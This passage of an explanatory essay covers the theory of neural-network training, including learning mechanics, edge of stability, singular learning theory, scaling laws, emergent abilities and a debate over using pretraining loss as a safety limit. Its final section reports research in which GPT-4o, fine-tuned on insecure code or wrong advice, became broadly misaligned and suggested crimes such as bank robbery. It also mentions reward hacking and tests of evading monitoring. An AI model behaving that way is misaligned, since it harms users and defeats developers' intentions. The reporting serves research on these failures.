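Here k is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are normally highest for the right answer, but the pizza's scores are weaker when a and b are far apart on the circle. If a and b are exactly opposite, such as 10 and 4, their average is the centre of the circle and all the scores are zero. Networks therefore combine several circles with different values of k. An observer can tell the two methods apart from the scores, but may not be able to from the final answers alone.

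Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in small transformers with constant attention, where each position draws equally on the others whatever the numbers are. Such a model can't easily multiply its inputs, so its architecture is a better explanation for the method than the learning rule is.

Researchers also disagree about how different the methods are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only hour on a 12-hour clock that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, groups of units respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, so each group narrows down the answer and together the groups identify it.

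Both descriptions can be correct. The shared one is more useful for explaining why such networks solve the task at all. The difference between the clock and the pizza matters for predicting which sums will be hardest for a network, or what will happen if someone alters one of its units.

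## Are there laws of training that hold without following each update?

Researchers found the clock and pizza algorithms by analyzing trained networks. With a theory of training, we might learn something about a network before anyone has examined or even trained it. Simon and colleagues believe such a theory is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics.

Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, and that part of the complexity lies in the data, which nobody has found a simple way to describe. They therefore look for aggregate quantities, such as the average loss on new examples, that follow simple laws even if the individual weights don't, rather than trying to predict every weight. They can test such laws quickly because they can rerun training as often as they like and change one ingredient at a time.

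### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues base their case on five bodies of research. One covers simplified networks with exactly solvable equations. Another covers networks of infinite size, much as the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many molecules but still works for a litre of air. Theorists discovered the difference between lazy and rich training by studying networks with infinitely wide layers.

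Researchers have also found laws by measurement before anyone could derive them. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation. Another is neural collapse: by the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer responds in nearly the same way to every example of a class, and the average responses to the different classes are equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle.

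Other laws concern the settings that engineers choose. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of updates often leaves gradient descent on nearly the same path. Scaling weights and step sizes in a particular way keeps the best learning rate almost constant as a network gets wider, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one.

The last body of research finds that very different systems can end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If a detail of a system doesn't affect the result, a theory can leave it out.

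Some of these laws help engineers train a network but don't predict much about what it will learn. Deep linear networks and the edge of stability are more useful cases here because their theories predict the course of training quantitatively.

### One growth curve per pattern

Suppose the two-weight network has a target of s instead of 1, and its weights start out small and equal. With small steps, the product u = ab grows according to

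du/dt = 2ηu(s − u)

where η is the learning rate and t counts updates. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow again at the end because s − u is small. The result is an S-shaped curve.

Now suppose we train a deep linear network (one without non-linear functions) to output two measurements for each of two trees, 2 and 1 for an oak and 1 and 2 for a pine. Each tree has its own input unit. We can write the four numbers as a table, with a semicolon between the rows, and split it into two patterns:

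(2, 1; 1, 2) = 3 × (½, ½; ½, ½) + 1 × (½, −½; −½, ½)

The first pattern, with a strength of 3, is what the trees have in common, and the second, with a strength of 1, is how they differ. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits any table this way.

Saxe and colleagues showed that the equations for the whole network can separate into one equation per pattern. This requires uncorrelated inputs of equal size and starting weights that line up with the patterns. Each pattern then grows like its own two-weight network, with the pattern's strength as the target:

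u(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/u₀), where E = e^(2ηst)

Here u₀ is the starting value. With η = 0.01 and u₀ = 0.001 for both patterns, the formula gives:

| Updates | Shared pattern (target 3) | Difference (target 1) | Outputs for the oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.18 and 0.17 |
| 190 | 2.90 | 0.04 | 1.47 and 1.43 |
| 345 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.75 and 1.25 |
| 500 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 1.98 and 1.02 |

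The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the stronger pattern first. After 190 updates, it has learned what trees are like but hardly distinguishes an oak from a pine. This helps explain why, in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, gradient descent learned broad categories before fine ones, as children do.

We can calculate the outputs after 500 updates without calculating the first 499. Unlike with the logistic map, small errors in the starting point have little effect on the prediction. If u₀ were ten times smaller, the network would learn the two patterns about 38 and 115 updates later, but in the same order and with the same final outputs. The theory also predicts that a network with one hidden unit, too few to learn both patterns, would learn only the shared one, so it would always output 1.5 for both measurements of both trees.

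The theory is less informative about internal representation because it allows the hidden layer to represent the patterns along any set of perpendicular directions, so the starting weights determine which units respond to which pattern.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each. A linear network with small random starting weights approximately followed the predicted curves, although its starting weights did not line up with the patterns. A network with a non-linear function did too, but they warn that this probably depends on the task. According to Simon and colleagues, non-linear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but nobody has a comparable formula for non-linear networks in general.

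### Training at the edge of stability

The formula for linear networks assumes very small steps. With larger steps, an update can overshoot. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so each update replaces x with (1 − ηS)x. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, x changes sign and halves at every update, so it shrinks towards zero. With S = 210, x changes sign and grows by 10% at every update, and after 50 updates it is more than 100 times its original size.

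The sharpness S of a network's loss is its curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Traditional theory assumes that gradient descent works because the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In this example, that threshold is 200.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image classifier on some of the CIFAR-10 photographs with η = 0.01, using all the training examples for each update. The sharpness rose to 200 after about 2,900 updates. The weights then began to swing back and forth, and the loss went up. But training did not fail, because the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the swings died down. For the rest of the run, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell unevenly, a pattern researchers call the edge of stability.

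We can see why the sharpness drops in a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½yx² − ½y

This describes a valley, where x is the position across it and y is the position along it. On the valley floor, where x = 0, the sharpness is y. The floor slopes down as y increases, so gradient descent moves towards larger y, where the walls are steeper. With η = 0.01, each update on the floor raises y by 0.005.

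Once y passes 200, x starts to swing from side to side in growing steps. The slope for y is ½x² − ½. At x = 2 the slope is 1.5, so an update lowers y by 0.015. The same happens at x = −2, because squaring removes the sign. Large swings therefore push y back below 200. The swings then shrink, and y can rise again.

Traditional analyses miss this because they treat the curvature as constant. In a network, the curvature depends on the weights, and swings in either direction push the weights towards flatter regions. The rise in sharpness itself is less well understood. Simon and colleagues say that researchers have proved it for deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

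### Averaging out the swings

The exact swings are hard to predict, especially when a network swings in several directions at once, which Cohen and colleagues say often leads to chaotic behaviour. But their average size is easier to find. In the valley example, y can stay near 200 only if its upward and downward movements cancel, which means ½x² − ½ must average zero. So x² must average 1, whatever the individual swings look like.

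Cohen and colleagues used this reasoning to derive an equation for the average path of the weights, which they call a central flow. When the network swings in only one direction, the equation is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The first term in the brackets is ordinary gradient descent with very small steps. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. σ² is the average squared size of the swings, and only one value of it keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. In the valley example, that value is 1. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the second term disappears.

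They tested central flows on six architectures, including a transformer, using photographs and a sorting task. The predicted path generally stayed close to the real one in weight space, much closer than gradient descent with very small steps did. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the average size of the swings and, in most cases, the network's outputs. The equation can therefore predict how the swings affect the network's path without modeling most of their detail.

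The prediction gets worse with large learning rates, spikes in training, and networks that contain abrupt functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is also less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss used for next-word prediction, than for squared error. The derivation is informal and doesn't cover minibatches or momentum, which are standard in large training runs. Cohen and colleagues did derive a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. They found that RMSProp's swings push it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps and so train faster.

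Calculating a central flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks on small datasets, and they recommend it as a tool for understanding training. So it doesn't refute the claim that people have to run the training to find out how it ends, though it does show which details of the run they can ignore.

The equation shows that the learning rate sets a ceiling on sharpness as well as the speed of training, so doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the ceiling from 200 to 100. But the derivation never uses the fact that L is the loss of a neural network, so we can't use it to predict how a lower ceiling would change the features a network learns, or which examples it would get right.

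Several papers have since refined the theory. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow more systematically for losses shaped like a sharp valley. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another averaged equation, in which the swings take time to grow. This equation reproduces how sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds sharpness at 2/η from the start. Both equations matched how the loss changed during training on a convolutional network.

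### Why training might happen in stages

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is another attempt to explain why networks learn some things before others. It is a theory of Bayesian inference, which gives every possible set of weights a probability that depends on how well those weights fit the data, rather than updating one set of weights step by step.

Neural networks are "singular" because many different weights can compute the same function. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this freedom. Near a solution, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. In the two-weight network, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution, so the low-loss weights form a thin strip along the curve. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the strip becomes 10 times narrower, so λ = ½. If the data fixed both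 weights separately, the region would be a small patch around one point. The same change in ε would make its area 100 times smaller, so λ would be 1.

A low λ means that many nearby weights work about as well. After n examples, Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 2, and a complicated one has L = 0.4 and λ = 10. With 100 examples, the simple solution scores 59 and the complicated one 86. With 1,000 examples, the scores are 514 and 469, so the complicated solution wins. The switch comes at about 500 examples and is sudden, even though both scores change smoothly.

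In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such stages in a language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ throughout training and divided the run at the points where λ briefly stopped changing. In the first 900 updates, the model learned which tokens commonly follow which. By update 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Between then and update 17,000, it developed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

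The match is impressive because the researchers had not told their method to look for any of these skills. But λ fell during one stage, although the usual account of these transitions is that it rises, and the researchers found no important change in the model during the fifth and last stage. They also describe the connection to Bayesian inference as an analogy. The theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, not what gradient descent does after a given number of updates.

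### When an example helps and when it hurts

If a network learns in stages, the same training example could help at one time and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, first tested this on a deep linear network that learned the properties of plants and animals. Giving the dog example more importance helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but made it worse on sparrows later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example confirmed this.

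They then used Bayesian influence functions, described earlier, to measure how different kinds of token affect one another in the Pythia language models at different points in training. Very early on, training on opening brackets and similar marks helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to strengthen after about 128 updates and peaked at around 30,000, which fits earlier findings about when Pythia models develop the induction circuit.

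Lee and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch and gave repeated patterns extra weight at different times. Doing this as the induction circuit was starting to form sped up its formation much more than doing it earlier. This is good evidence that the effect of data depends on when the model sees it, but weaker evidence for singular learning theory, because the equations of the deep linear network already imply that the influence of data changes sign during training.

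Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether this kind of geometry can locate a skill inside a larger model. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, chooses the right closing bracket for a nested sequence. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". They first altered the model's internal activity to identify the parts that do this, then examined all 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points in training.

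For each component, the study measured how much the model's predictions changed when the component's output was removed, and how sensitive the predictions were to small changes in its weights. Changes in the two measures from one saved version to the next had a median rank correlation of 0.51, but much of this came from a trend shared across the whole model. A change in sensitivity is therefore better evidence that the model is changing than of which component is responsible. Other measures were more specific to individual components, but one of them missed the continued growth of a component that was already part of the bracket circuit.

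### Is a theory of deep learning a realistic goal?

Simon and colleagues respond to several objections to their programme, including that decades of work have produced no general theory of neural networks. They reply that the most successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These are reasons to keep looking for a general theory, but they don't show that one exists.

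Critics also argue that linear networks are too simple for us to learn much about language models from them. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of complete language models will take a long time, but they point out that engineers already use theories of small parts to choose learning rates for large models, design new learning rules, and trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. This is a good answer for engineers, but it is less helpful for predicting whether a planned model will be able to write computer viruses.

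Another objection is that AI might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs with AI's help. That prediction looks weaker now that a Claude model has found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm without human input. But Simon and colleagues also say that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI, and that still applies whoever finds the theory.

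Some critics say that equations for weights can't describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, but concede that learning mechanics is the furthest from questions about behaviour. Theories of training can currently predict the smoothed loss and sharpness of some small networks, and the order of learning in simple cases, but not which facts or skills a large model will have.

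Simon and colleagues also discuss whether researchers need a theory of data more than a theory of deep learning, and they think both are necessary. The example of the oak and the pine shows why. The formula predicted everything the network would learn, but only because we gave it a complete table of the facts and their strengths. Nobody knows how to write such a table for trillions of tokens of text, or which statistics it should contain.

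Even a good theory of data might not be enough to predict what a particular model will learn, since the random seed alone determined which grammatical rule some of the question-forming models learned. A theory that averages over seeds might at best predict what proportion of models would learn each rule.

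## Does a falling loss tell us which capabilities will appear?

Before training a large model, engineers can estimate its average loss from much smaller training runs. They can forecast this loss better than almost anything else about the model. Forecasting which skills the model will have at that loss would be far more useful, but since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether anyone can do it.

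### Scaling laws

Forecasts of the loss rely on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by roughly a tenth, over a range of many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a more detailed formula:

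L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody could predict every word of a text. The other two terms are the cost of having a finite model and finite data. The formula gives:

| Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
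| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 |

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so each row takes about 100 times as much as the row above. The loss falls by 0.45, then 0.22, then 0.11.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On the MMLU exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. The formula therefore ranked the two models correctly, but it can't be used to predict that this difference in loss would raise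 the exam score by 7.5 points.

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI showed in 2024 that the formula's published constants fit Hoffmann's own data poorly. Any set of constants also applies only to a particular kind of architecture, data and learning rule, so the same formula needs new constants when the data improves.

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate within a single training recipe. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Results like this encouraged the hope that regulators could plan ahead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes scaling laws as roughly predicting the capabilities a training run will produce, so that a government could use a developer's inputs to estimate what kind of advance to expect.

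### Rare skills in a smooth average

Predicting the loss is different from predicting which capabilities will appear, because the loss is an average over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model suddenly learns to add, so its probability for the right answer jumps from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.01, but the average falls by only about 0.00005, which is too small to see on a chart.

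A drop of 0.05 in the loss could come from a thousand skills that each lower it a little, or from slightly better guesses about commas. The curve looks the same in both cases. It can stay smooth even if every skill arrives abruptly, as long as the skills arrive at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) shows that the loss can follow a power law in this way if a network learns separate skills in order of how often the text requires them, and those frequencies also follow a power law.

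### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, models did no better than guessing until their training used far more computation than the arithmetic jumps had required.

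Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the way researchers mark the answers. If an answer is n tokens long, all of them must be right, and the model's average loss on them is ℓ, the probability of a fully correct answer is

P = e^(−nℓ)

If a model gets each token right 80% of the time, it gets a 20-token answer fully right only 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), which looks like zero on a short test. At 90% per token, it gets the full answer right 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A steady rise in accuracy per token can therefore take the test score from apparently zero to a good pass.

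Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing the right option from a list. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. By choosing a strict enough measure, they also made abilities appear to emerge in image networks, where nobody had reported this.

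This is a strong result, but "mirage" is an unfortunate word for it because the abrupt rise in useful answers is real. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the person using it cares about the whole answer. The argument instead undermines the claim that nobody could have predicted the rise. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress.

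To calculate P with the formula, we also need the loss on the task's answers, which the average loss doesn't give us. The simplest use of the formula, with one fixed probability per token, assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that has the wrong method for a sum will tend to get several digits wrong together.

Some sudden improvements in performance still appear when researchers change the measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same pretraining loss and found that they had about the same scores, which supports using loss as a guide. But on some tests, including MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, even when the researchers used measures that give partial credit. They could locate this threshold only because they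 had models with losses above and below it.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of copying a digit correctly rise abruptly during training, and that measure has no pass threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that differences between random seeds can also make a jump appear in the wrong place.

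### Progress that the score conceals

Small networks are the clearest case of learning that doesn't show up in either the score or the ordinary loss. The transformer that learned division modulo 97 fitted its training examples long before it could solve new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this kind of delay and named it grokking. Someone who stopped such a run halfway would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

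Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found out what was happening during the delay. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The finished network used the clock method with five circles. They then calculated two additional losses throughout the training run. The first used only the parts of the network's output that belonged to the five circles, to measure how well the clock method worked alone. The second removed those parts, to measure how well the network did on its training examples without the clock method.

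During roughly the first 1,400 updates, the network memorised. From then until about update 9,400, its ordinary losses on training and new examples stayed nearly flat, but the loss with only the circles fell and the loss without them rose. The network was building the clock method and relying less on memorised answers, though what remained of the memorised solution still spoiled its answers to new sums. The learning rule included weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Between about updates 9,400 and 14,000, this removed most of what remained of the memorised solution. The loss on new examples did not collapse until then.

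So the sudden success followed thousands of updates of steady progress that an internal measurement could detect. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, so they could not have used these two losses to predict that a network would learn the clock method. Hoogland and colleagues could track the local learning coefficient without such advance knowledge, but a change in it doesn't show which skill is forming.

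Grokking also depends on training a network on the same few examples thousands of times. Developers pretrain large models on so much text that they repeat far less of it, so a long delay between memorising and generalising is probably less common in pretraining, at least for the model as a whole.

### Forecasting scores from small models

Engineers usually forecast a model's accuracy on a particular test in two steps. First, they train a series of small models and fit a curve that predicts the loss on the test's correct answers from the number of weights and training tokens. Then they fit a second, S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from this loss.

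In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to forecast the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The small models used about 1% as much computation as the larger ones. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the real accuracy. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, which could easily lead someone comparing two datasets to choose the wrong one.

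*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, they jumped, got worse with scale, fluctuated, or showed no trend at all. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also make a predictable trend unpredictable.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues explain why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from the loss. The loss depends on the probability of the right answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right. If a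 larger model gives them 4% and 5%, its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

Trends in smaller models predicted GPT-4's performance well on one test but would have been misleading on another. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often it would solve problems in a programming test. After OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, the forecast was accurate for most groups of the rest. Another test asked whether a bet had been wise given the odds, in cases where a wise bet had lost or an unwise one had won. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

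Losses are also hard to compare across years because the best training text changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. A model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training text, so they could not rank the models by their loss on one fixed text and used the average score on ten fairly easy tests instead. By that measure, the changes in data that make losses hard to compare also contributed the most progress. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better architectures, learning rules and settings together cut it by a factor of 3.7.

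### Loss as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a private sample of its own code. Loss is also called "log-perplexity", because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still matches people's impressions of real-world performance.

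GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 reached 0.91 and could make good use of written reasoning. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came at losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. As the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. These small per-token differences compound, so for a typical stretch of 20 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the true text about 20 times the probability that a model at 0.91 gives it.

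Pachocki concludes that lowering the loss is the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects more of them at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be, and that nobody could tell in advance which skills would appear at the earlier values. His forecast may be enough reason to prepare, but a safety team can't use it to decide what to test for.

The size of the next step is hard to judge because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3.

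The evidence also doesn't establish that the lower loss caused the new skills. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nearly everything about the models improved over the same years, so almost any measure of progress would correlate with any other. The chart also shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

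Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capability measures began to rise faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. An index based on one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like those. If that explains the difference, then which skills improved depended on what the later training rewarded.

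### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, by now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections concern its use as a limit. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

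| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan found the same thing in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 while the pretraining loss hardly changed.

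The table counts less against Pachocki's weaker claim. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss has the higher score, and OpenAI trained neither to reason at length as it trained o1 and o3. Loss may be a fair guide among models with similar later training. Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not capture the benefits of written reasoning, and he thinks later training draws out abilities that models gained in pretraining. That could be true, but testing it would require a way to measure an ability before anyone has drawn it out.

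Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure once it becomes a limit, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks run after all training ends and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies because each model divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of ¼. The first treats the word as one token and has a loss of 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of ½, and has an average loss of 0.69, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's division into tokens and its private test text, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Microsoft's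 AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that comparisons between companies might require loss per byte of text instead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a different objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low loss does not prove that a model's statements are accurate.

### A bend in the curve

Even the loss can depart from its trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. From the scaling table above, we would expect the opposite, because each further increase in computation brings a smaller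 gain.

In a comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs. Pachocki's account is broadly consistent with this, since he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. If gw is right, the scaling laws didn't fail. They predict loss from the size of a run, given a fixed recipe, so someone using a chart to forecast progress by date also has to guess when a company will change the size or the recipe.

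### The record of human forecasts

People who forecast capabilities directly can also underestimate them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses a forecast of METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best model completes half the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but early that year METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had to guess how long people would need for many of them.

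OpenAI's researchers were surprised too, although they had much better information. They had the loss curve and had been giving their models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki still describes the results as surreal.

Benchmarks may also make models look more capable than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, in which the length of task that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The breakthroughs in mathematics that Pachocki describes are compatible with this data, because reinforcement learning can directly reward solving a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, but it cannot directly reward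 much of a researcher's daily work.

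## Can training on a narrow task change a model's knowledge and aims everywhere?

Most of the side effects of fine-tuning described so far were fairly mild. One model, for example, stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. In 2025, researchers reported a side effect that looked more like a change of character.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and some of its answers were malicious. They called this emergent misalignment. A system is misaligned if its aims or conduct conflict with what its developers intended, and this misalignment was emergent because nobody had trained the model to behave this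 way outside programming.

A control model was trained on the same kind of insecure code, but the users in its training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore depended on what supplying the code implied about the assistant, not on the flawed code alone.

The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to grant requests it would normally refuse. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for harmful help while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

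In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and tested how far it extends. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

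Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on cartoonish mistakes gave more absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

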